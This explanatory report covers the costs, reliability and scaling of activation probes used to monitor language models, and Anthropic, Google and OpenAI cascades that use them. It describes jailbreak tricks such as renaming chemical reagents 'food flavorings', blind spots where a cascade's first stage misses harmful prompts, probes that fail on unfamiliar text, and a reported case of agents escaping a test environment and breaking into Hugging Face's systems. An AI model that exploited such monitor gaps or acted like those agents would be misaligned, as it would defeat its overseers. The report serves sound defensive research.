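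Storing activations takes more planning. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the activations for those 70 million tokens would fill about 92 terabytes, while a single layer's would fill 1.1 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read one layer, recommend saving activations to disk so that engineers can quickly try many probe designs. They note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read many layers, instead recommend recomputing them during training. Long inputs make storage harder, and training on them takes more than ten times the resources.

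Fitting the probe itself takes so little computation that teams do it repeatedly. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of a probe from different random starting points and kept the best, and Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations for each dataset.

Staff time is probably a larger expense than computation. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with work on the infrastructure for their probes and classifiers. Engineers can reuse most labelled texts by running them through the new model, but they still have to choose thresholds and test the result. The number of new labels needed for a new kind of harm depends on the harm and the method. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that a probe may fail silently on a kind of harm missing from its training data and cannot adapt without retraining, whereas a full language model can reason about unfamiliar text.

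These costs rise with the number of models and harms, not directly with the size of any model. A company that releases models more often incurs them more often. If future models kept changing their own weights while in use, as Byrnes expects, engineers might have to check and refit their probes continually.

### The same text can give different numbers

A model's activations for a given text can differ slightly between runs. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. The number format also matters, because 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

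Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size and the number format and counted how many individual verdicts flipped.

Between the two runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed for probes that read the twentieth token of the model's reply. Most of the changes in the second group happened because the reply itself was different. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. About 0.15% of verdicts flipped when both runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9% when the tokens differed. An external classifier would also be reading a different reply in those cases, so most of this instability isn't specific to probes.

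The flips were almost equally common in both directions, and AUROC barely changed. A company would therefore see about the same number of alarms, but an investigator who reruns a conversation to find out why a probe flagged it may find that the probe no longer flags it.

Khatri used easy tasks, classifying film reviews and spotting spam, and batches of at most 16. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder cases and at very low false positive rates. One remedy is to use 32-bit numbers, which removed all the flips caused by batch size in his tests but take twice the memory of 16-bit ones. Another is to run the finished reply through the monitored model again under fixed conditions and probe that run, which adds the computation of a second pass.

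### Access to the model

Even a company that runs its own model may have trouble reading activations with the usual software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has no built-in way to read important internal states, and describes a plug-in that adds one.

Customers and outside auditors, who usually can't read a commercial model's activations, could run the conversation through an open model and probe that one instead. But they would have to run the whole open model, which takes about 2N operations per token, so their method would need as much computation as an external classifier the size of the open model.

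## Do probes detect more as models grow?

In most experiments so far, probes detect more when the monitored model is larger. The most thorough evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who measured probe error (1 minus AUROC) on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The error fell along a predictable curve as model size increased. There is less evidence for larger models, and a few studies found no improvement or even a decline.

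### Datasets hard enough to show improvement

Many public AI safety datasets are too easy to show whether probes detect more as models grow. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them with a classifier that only counts words, and it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. On half of them, a probe trained on 32 examples scored 0.90 or more, which left little room for improvement with a larger model.

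They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One truth judgement pair contains the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" in place of "Army". In the general harm dataset, one request asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version asks about stage money. The jailbreak dataset puts such requests inside text meant to make a model comply, and the prompt injection dataset hides them in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The sycophancy dataset shows an assistant agreeing with a user's claim, which is either true or false. The policy violation dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and with one it doesn't. Each dataset has up to a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

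Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families (a family is a developer's set of similar models in different sizes). All 20 were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The probes' training sets ranged from 32 to a million labelled examples. One type of probe reads a single layer at the last token of the prompt. The other, borrowed from the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, reads all layers and scores every token.

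### The size law

The Qwen2.5 family has seven sizes, more than any other in the study. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth judgement fell from 0.18 on the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on the one with 72 billion. The seven results lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *A* is the error at 1 billion, and α determines how fast the error falls. Wu and Wei estimated A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. For the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, the law gives an error of 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or about 0.059.

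Under this power law, each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error requires a model about 25 times as large.

Some of this improvement may come from larger models having learned more facts. If a model has never learned which force Bruce Darnell served in, its activations can't reveal whether the statement is true. The sycophancy dataset partly tests this explanation, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that a chat version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model judged correctly. If greater knowledge explained the whole trend, the error should barely fall on this dataset, but it falls faster, by a factor of 0.75 per doubling. This suggests that larger models also represent the facts they have learned in a form that a simple probe can read more easily, although the small model may have judged some facts correctly by guessing.

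### The label law

Nobody has a million labelled examples of a new kind of misuse. With very few labels, a probe on any model does little better than guessing, which gives an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards the floor E(N) set by the size law. Wu and Wei describe this with a second equation, in which *D* is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

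The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has not yet covered. It equals 1 with no labels and one half when D√N equals *B*, a constant of about 3,400 for truth judgement on Qwen2.5. Because N is under a square root, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway to the floor.

With 1,000 labels, the two ends of the family compare as follows:

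| | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E(N) | 0.175 | 0.059 |
| D√N | 707 | 8,485 |
| Share of the distance left | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Predicted error | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The same 1,000 labels are predicted to produce a nearly useless probe on the small model and a moderately good one on the large model. The measured gap was even wider. The largest model needed 790 labels to reach an error of 0.15, so the predicted error of 0.18 at 1,000 labels is too pessimistic. To reach an error of 0.20, the smallest model needed about 310,000 labels and the largest about 480. The number of labels needed didn't fall steadily with model size, since the model with 7 billion parameters needed twice as many as the one with 3 billion.

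These datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but a real service has plenty of ordinary traffic and perhaps a handful of confirmed bad cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this by training spam probes on as few as one to ten spam emails and a large number of legitimate ones. On Gemma-2-9B, using 1,750 legitimate emails rather than only as many as there were spam emails raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by an average of about 9 percentage points across their five best probes.

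They then repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models usually needed fewer spam examples, though a model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes beat one with 4 billion. They used only emails that the model could classify correctly, so the larger models' greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the trend. But spam is an easy concept, and they warn that the result may not hold for new and complex kinds of AI misbehaviour.

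If the pattern does hold more widely, developers will need fewer labels for each new kind of harm as their models grow.

### Simple probes catch up on large models

When trained on a million truth-judgement labels, the all-layer probe is more accurate than the last-token probe. Its AUROC lead shrinks as the model grows, from 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to less than 0.005 on the two largest. With only a few hundred labels, the last-token probe is more accurate at every model size.

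Wu and Wei also replaced the last-token probe's weighted sum with a small neural network. With a million labels, this lowered the average AUROC across 13 models by about 0.001. On this task, larger models did not require more elaborate probes. A developer who monitors a large model may lose little accuracy by using the one-layer probe, which takes less compute.

### The slope depends on the family and the task

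In all five families, the error on truth judgement follows a power law, but the slopes are very different. The last column below shows how many times larger a model would have to be to halve the error, if its family's law continued to hold.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error after each doubling | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9 billion | × 0.76 | 5.5 times |
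| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31 billion | × 0.79 | 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72 billion | × 0.86 | 25 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32 billion | × 0.89 | 54 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14 billion | × 0.93 | 780 times |

Detection improves with size for Ministral-3, but the improvement hardly matters in practice. The slope also comes from only three models that differ less than fourfold in size, and estimates from such narrow ranges are unreliable. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The negative value means that the larger model of that pair did slightly worse. When they used four sizes covering at least a ninefold range, the estimates varied only between 0.17 and 0.25.

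The task matters as much as the family. The following errors come from the size laws that Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5:

| Task | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion | Error after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.07 | 0.01 | × 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | 0.15 | 0.02 | × 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | 0.11 | 0.04 | × 0.88 |
| Truth judgement | 0.17 | 0.06 | × 0.86 |
| Policy violation | 0.14 | 0.06 | × 0.89 |
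| Jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.07 | × 0.87 |

The jailbreak and general harm datasets draw on the same pairs of requests. Wrapping a request in jailbreak text makes it harder to classify at every model size. The gap narrows as models grow, but on the largest model the error is still about seven times as high with the jailbreak text as without it.

For both types of probe, error fell as model size increased in all 30 combinations of the six tasks and five model families. The all-layer probe's error fell most slowly for policy violations on Gemma-4, where each doubling of model size reduced it by less than 3%.

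### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested how well their size law predicts results it wasn't fitted to. They fitted it to the smallest three or more models of a family and predicted the error on the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

The error differs little between models of neighbouring sizes, so even a crude forecast that the next model will match the last one does fairly well. By a different standard, being within 25% of the measured error, the law succeeded in 72% of cases and the crude forecast in 49%. Predicting across a larger gap in size is a more convincing test. Using only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models (up to 3 billion parameters), the law predicted the error at 32 and 72 billion parameters to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the crude forecast.

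These forecasts assume plenty of labels. Across the range from 32 to a million labels, the predictions for the two largest models came within 0.02 of the actual error only 39% of the time. A miss of 0.02 is large when the error is about 0.05.

The laws were also useful for choosing a probe. Based on models with up to 14 billion parameters, they predicted that on the 32-billion-parameter model the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels. The measured figure was 9,100.

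### Evidence from larger models and other properties

Some of the best evidence from models with more than 72 billion parameters concerns lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, to lie or be honest about trivia they knew. They tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes, and all four worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and detection, which would be 1 if detection always improved with capability, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend is clear but has many exceptions, and it applies only to lies that a prompt requested, since the probes did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie.

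*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also reports that probes get better at detecting AI agents secretly working on a task the user did not request as the monitored model grows. The models studied included Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of test scenarios, and more training data improved the results.

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise what they call metacognitive states, such as whether a model treats a question as a graded test or as casual conversation. They created each state by changing the wording of the prompt. Average accuracy across six such states, where guessing would give 0.50, rose on Qwen3 models from 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 at 14 billion, and to about 1.00 at 30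 and 235 billion.

The one model Li and colleagues tested from another family, Llama-4-Scout, did not fit the pattern. It has 109 billion parameters, but its average was only 0.74, and for one state the probe did worse than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's design and training matter as well as its size. That may be right, but the Llama-4 figures look unreliable. All six are multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places, as they would be if the test had used only seven examples per state. The method described in the paper should leave 80.

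The trend also appears outside safety. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained simple probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and tested them on 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13% of the datasets for a model with 14 million parameters and on 94% for one with 14 billion. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector of factual errors on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The detector's AUROC improved with model size on one dataset and stayed level on another.

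Other results suggest that probes don't always detect more as models grow. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of six paired items and trained probes to recover which item went with which. On the two smallest Pythia models, probe accuracy was close to chance. From 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, it was much higher but roughly flat, at 0.65 to 0.71. Three models spanning a sevenfold difference in size could be too few to show a trend, but probes improved with size across every three neighbouring Qwen2.5 models in Wu and Wei's data, so the flat result may reflect a real difference between tasks or model families.

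Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary use better in larger models. The Qwen models did not follow this trend, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis, partly because they suspected that the models' training data was contaminated. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a scaling law than it would be if the trend had held for every model family tested.

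As models grow, probes can also get worse on unfamiliar data while staying accurate on familiar data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models of every size had a nearly perfect AUROC on the kind of data used to train them. On texts in distracting styles, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one.

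Model size may partly be a proxy for how well a model has learned. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on truth judgement at several points in the training of OLMo-3 models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released version. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the error early in training was 0.177, higher than on the fully trained smaller model. This could help explain why results differ so much between model families of similar size, and why lie detection correlates with general capability in Cooney and colleagues' experiment.

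### From 72 billion parameters to frontier models

If the size law for truth judgement on Qwen2.5 continued to 1,000 billion parameters, the error would be about 0.03, but nobody has tested that assumption at that scale. A pure power law predicts that the error eventually approaches zero. Wu and Wei found almost no sign of a lower limit in their data, but they note that researchers who fitted a similar law to image-recognition models had to include one, which more computing power did not remove. Mislabelled examples alone would eventually create such a limit.

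It is also unclear whether the law should use the total or the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion parameters, and found an error of 0.044. The family's law predicts that error for a dense model with about 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.028 at 35 billion and 0.089 at 3 billion. A similar Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters performed like a dense model with about 15 billion. Using total parameter counts may therefore make very large mixture-of-experts models look easier to probe than they are.

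The reliance on base models is a smaller problem, at least for truth judgement. Probes on the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes had 13% to 40% lower error than probes on the base versions at 100,000 labels, and α was 0.30 instead of 0.27. Further training also lowered the error on OLMo-3. On a post-trained Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, the error was 0.036, slightly higher than the 0.032 predicted by the law for its family's base models. All these results come from the last-token probe on one task. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) adds some evidence on harmful requests. In four model families, probes trained on a base model had a similar AUROC on its chat version and on a reasoning model derived from it.

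The absolute error rates are hard to interpret because the data are constructed. Minimal pairs are much harder to classify than typical traffic, where few harmless requests are one phrase away from a harmful one, so a probe with an error of 0.06 on these pairs could do considerably better on ordinary conversations. It could also do worse, because real misuse includes long conversations, other languages and kinds of harm that the training data never covered.

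AUROC poses a more serious difficulty, because it says little about detection at very low false positive rates. For a rough conversion, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines what share of harmful texts the probe catches at any false positive rate:

| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
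| Truth judgement, 0.5 billion | 0.82 | 15% | 4% |
| Truth judgement, 72 billion | 0.944 | 47% | 20% |
| General harm, 72 billion | 0.991 | 85% | 60% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but they show how a large improvement in AUROC can still leave a probe missing most cases at a strict threshold. Wu and Wei refit their equations to the miss rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fit was about as good as it was for the probe error. This supports the shape of the trend, but a curve that fits well can still end at a high miss rate.

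Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

In Wu and Wei's experiments, no attacker rewrote a prompt after seeing that a probe had caught it. Their jailbreak dataset uses 257 public templates and four simple encodings, such as reversed word order. The fall in jailbreak error from 0.20 to 0.07 was therefore measured on a fixed collection of attacks, and is weak evidence of how long a determined user would need to find one that works.

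## How do deployed systems use probes, and what does the whole system cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use activation probes as the first stage of a cascade. The probe screens the traffic and passes only doubtful cases to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's cascade adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model it protects. Almost all of this goes to the second stage, so the system's total compute depends far more on how many cases the probe passes on than on how much compute the probe uses.

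### Anthropic's first comparison

Anthropic's early safeguards used separate language models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These classifiers were expensive. For example, screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Claude 3.5 Haiku raises running costs by about 25%. In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper classifiers that reuse what the monitored model has already computed.

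They trained every classifier on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested it on about 6,500 unseen harmful prompts. Roughly 4,000 of these were dangerous biology questions disguised, for instance, in a cipher or another language. The other 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier system. The harmless test prompts included many that only sounded harmful.

The study compared three probes. Two differ only in how they combine tokens, with one taking the mean and the other taking the peak of a moving average. The third, the suffix probe, ends the prompt by asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reads the activation at the last token. The researchers also tested a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, and four separate language models that cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the monitored model.

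| Classifier | Cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The 0.1% figure is illustrative. Anthropic keeps its model designs confidential, so the researchers chose round numbers instead of reporting measurements. For a linear probe that reads one layer, 0.1% is probably hundreds of times too high, since such a probe adds only a few parts per million or less to the model's operations. The suffix probe uses more compute because the model has to process the extra question. The retrained layer uses the same question, which probably accounts for about 3 of its 4.25 percentage points.

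Even at the inflated figure, the moving-average probe detected more than a classifier that used 20 times as much compute. Retraining 2 to 16 layers instead of one didn't clearly improve the results. But people wrote the 2,500 attack prompts to defeat other classifiers, so the study couldn't measure how well a probe resists attacks aimed at it.

### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried each cheap classifier as the first stage of a cascade. The cost of such a system is

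total cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

where the escalated share is the fraction of traffic that the first stage passes on. They counted only harmless traffic, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill.

Their second stage was the full-size model itself, retrained as a classifier, so reading a prompt a second time cost as much as processing it the first time. Suppose engineers can spend at most 5% of the monitored model's cost on the whole cascade. The formula then limits how much each first stage can escalate:

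| First stage | Its own cost | Largest share it can escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.6% classifier | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| 2% classifier | 2% | 3.0% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 2.0% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer is the better classifier, but it uses up most of the budget before the second stage runs, so the moving-average probe made the best first stage when the budget was below 5%. At larger budgets, the retrained layer generally did better. Both could reduce the cost of the full-size classifier more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

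In a cascade, a harmful prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second stage. The formula doesn't account for this weakness. If a probe escalates 98% of harmful prompts and the second stage detects 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Improving the second stage can't raise that above 98%. Engineers therefore set a low threshold for escalation and accept many false alarms at the first stage.

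### From two classifiers to a probe

Anthropic's first deployed design, called Constitutional Classifiers, used one language model to read prompts and another to read replies. The name refers to a "constitution" of written rules on permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples. The classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

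Classifying prompts and replies separately also let some attacks through. Attackers could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the reply then looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fixed this by replacing the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the two combined.

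To reduce the cost, they built a cascade from two language models. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of the traffic to it. If the second model's cost is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share they report. Most of the money therefore went on screening ordinary conversations, which a linear probe can do almost for free.

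### Fitting a probe to judge unfinished replies

The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, must be able to stop a reply while the model is still writing it, so its all-layer probe produces a score after each token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the usual fitting procedure in two ways to suit this task.

The first change, smoothing, replaces each token's total (the number *z* that goes into the sigmoid function) with the average of the last 16 totals during fitting. Suppose a single token has a total of 8 and the 15 before it have totals of −4. Without smoothing, the score at that token is above 0.999. With smoothing, the average is −3.25 and the score is only 0.04. If all 16 tokens have a total of 2, the smoothed score is 0.88. A brief spike therefore has little effect, but a sustained run of fairly high totals still counts. Much shorter and much longer windows both gave worse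 results. Once in use, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token window.

The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that fitting tries to reduce. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Under the ordinary loss, the shared paragraph counts as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on harmless text.

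Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave each position *t* in the text a weight that depends on its smoothed total:

weight at *t* = e^(z at *t*) / sum of e^z over all positions

Positions with high totals receive nearly all the weight. Take a short text with four positions, whose smoothed totals are −4, −4, −4 and 2. The first three positions get a weight of about 0.002 each, and the last gets 0.993. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

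| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.05 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | 0.55 | 2.11 |

If the probe gives a high score at the point where harm appears in a harmful exchange, the weighted loss is small, and training barely changes the low scores before that point. In a harmless exchange, the same high score produces a large loss, and training lowers it sharply. This matches live use, where one confident mistake can cut off a harmless reply. If a harmful exchange has low scores throughout, the weights are equal and the loss stays high, so the probe still learns from cases it missed.

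On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it.

### Escalation and the blended score

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned as an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two results, using the totals before the sigmoid function:

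final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

If the probe's total is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the final total is −0.8, which gives a score of 0.31. If the probe's total is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final total is 1.2 and the score is 0.77. The second-stage classifier can therefore clear an exchange that got a mildly suspicious score from the probe, but a high total from the probe can outweigh a negative total from the classifier.

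The 2025 study used a simpler rule, in which the second stage decided alone, but suggested including the first stage's score. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests, weighting them equally did nearly as well as the best possible weighting.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

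### Where the savings come from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The table gives compute as a percentage of what the earlier pair of classifiers needed.

| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
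| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, but the probe accounts for only part of that saving. A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut compute by a factor of 3. Adding a smaller language model as a first stage cut it by a further factor of about 1.8, and replacing that model with a probe cut it by another factor of about 8. The formula predicts this last factor well. With a probe that uses almost no compute and an escalated share of 5.5%, the total is 0.055 of the second stage's compute, compared with 0.43 when the first stage was the smaller language model.

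Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the first system's 23.7% is 0.8%. However, the 1% is for Opus 4.0 and the 0.05% flag rate is for Sonnet 4.5, so the two figures don't describe the same system on the same model. The same second stage would add a larger percentage to the cost of a model that is cheaper to run than Opus.

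If the probe escalated 5.5% of Opus traffic too, an overhead of 1% would imply that the second stage costs about 18% as much as Opus for each exchange it reads. The two parts of the formula are then very unequal:

- probe: about 0.001% of the model's compute, using the estimate for an all-layer probe on a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192
- second stage: 5.5% × 18%, or about 1%

A more accurate probe that escalated half as much traffic to the second stage would halve the system's overhead, while eliminating the probe's own overhead would save almost nothing. Even if the probe's overhead were as high as the illustrative 0.1%, the second stage would still account for about nine-tenths of the total.

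The share of exchanges escalated depends on how cautious the engineers are. On their collection of past attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found that a cascade with a probe could outperform the Haiku classifier at a hundredth of its cost, which means escalating no more than about 1% of exchanges. In production the probe escalated 5.5%, so the saving was closer to 18-fold. At Google, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from a probe and Gemini Flash that had a lower test loss than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google's probes read only the user's side of the conversation (*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, 2026), while Anthropic's read both sides.

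The formula also assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. But long conversations give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, and a second-stage classifier has to read them in full. If escalated exchanges were twice as long as average, the second stage would need twice as much compute as calculated from the escalated share.

### Does the system get cheaper as models grow?

A linear probe's share of the compute falls as the monitored model gets wider, but the cascade's share may not. If the second stage has to grow in proportion to the monitored model to keep judging well, 5.5% of its compute is the same fraction of the total at every model size. The overhead would then stay low, near 1%.

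The overhead falls if the second stage can stay small or if probes on larger models can escalate less traffic. Wu and Wei's scaling experiments suggest that the escalated share could fall considerably. On their general harm task, the probe's AUROC rose from about 0.93 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.991 on one with 72 billion. Suppose again that the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the probe must escalate 95% of harmful cases. It would then also escalate about 33% of harmless traffic on the small model and about 4% on the large one. If the second stage costs 18% as much to run as the monitored model, the overhead drops from about 6% to 0.8%.

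This calculation is rough, and the test data contained pairs of texts that are unusually hard to tell apart. But it does show that a probe that detects more on a larger model also reduces the cost of the second stage.

### Two earlier refusal rates

The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% looks like a large or a small improvement depending on which earlier system it is compared with. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give a rate of 0.38% from the original Constitutional Classifiers research and 0.073% for their own later implementation of the two-classifier design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

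The new rate is 87% lower than 0.38%, which is the reduction Anthropic advertises, and about 32% lower than 0.073%. It is higher than the exchange classifier's 0.038% and the 0.036% of the cascade without a probe. Anthropic measured these rates on different models and at different times, so small differences may not mean much. On these figures, though, the probe made the system much cheaper to run but did not reduce refusals.

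The 0.05% counts every flagged exchange, including those the system was right to flag, so it is also not quite a false positive rate. The two rates are close only if harmful requests are a small share of what the system flags.

### One million exchanges

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and its system has a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the probe escalates 5.5% of the traffic, as in Anthropic's trial, the numbers are:

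| | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Read by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Read by the second stage | 55,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged, at most | 10 |

Even if the system catches all ten harmful exchanges, only 10 of its 510 flags (about 2%) are correct. A false positive rate of 0.38% would produce 3,800 false alarms, and 0.3% of flags would be correct. A company that blocked everything the probe escalated would refuse about 55,000 harmless requests.

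Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows a flag. A user who gets a wrong refusal can rephrase the question, so a rate of one in 2,000 may be tolerable. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would punish about 50 innocent users for each guilty one. At five minutes per check, people would need about 43 hours to review all 510 flags, and more than 4,500 hours to review everything the probe escalated.

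The false alarms are unlikely to affect all users equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Suppose 10,000 of the million exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and all 500 false alarms are among them. The service would then refuse 5% of legitimate scientific questions, a hundred times its overall rate. This difference can be almost impossible to see in averages over all traffic.

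### Testing, bugs and delays

Computing costs don't include the cost of testing the system. For the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for the most successful attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think companies need to repeat such tests regularly, because a system tuned only on synthetic examples can do well on those and fail on other inputs.

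They also found that ordinary software bugs could work as jailbreaks. For example, a mistake in how the system passes text to a classifier can make an accurate classifier useless. A cascade has more parts that can fail this way than a single classifier, so some of the money saved on compute has to go into testing the connections between those parts.

The delay for users is small. A probe can score each token while the model is generating the reply, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one pass of its own after the text appears. In a cascade, that extra pass delays only the escalated exchanges.

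### Monitoring agents for misbehaviour

The systems at Anthropic and Google look for harmful requests from users. OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company expanded this monitoring after a July 2026 incident in which agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

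OpenAI's monitoring has four layers. Probes come first, with thresholds set low to catch as many cases as possible, which also causes more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person.

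The system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The sample partly makes up for the main weakness of a cascade, which is that the reviewer would otherwise see only what the probes flag. If the probes miss 50 similar cases, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, which the reviewer might recognise.

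Sampling adds a term to the cost formula:

total cost = probe cost + (escalated share + 5% of the rest) × second-stage cost

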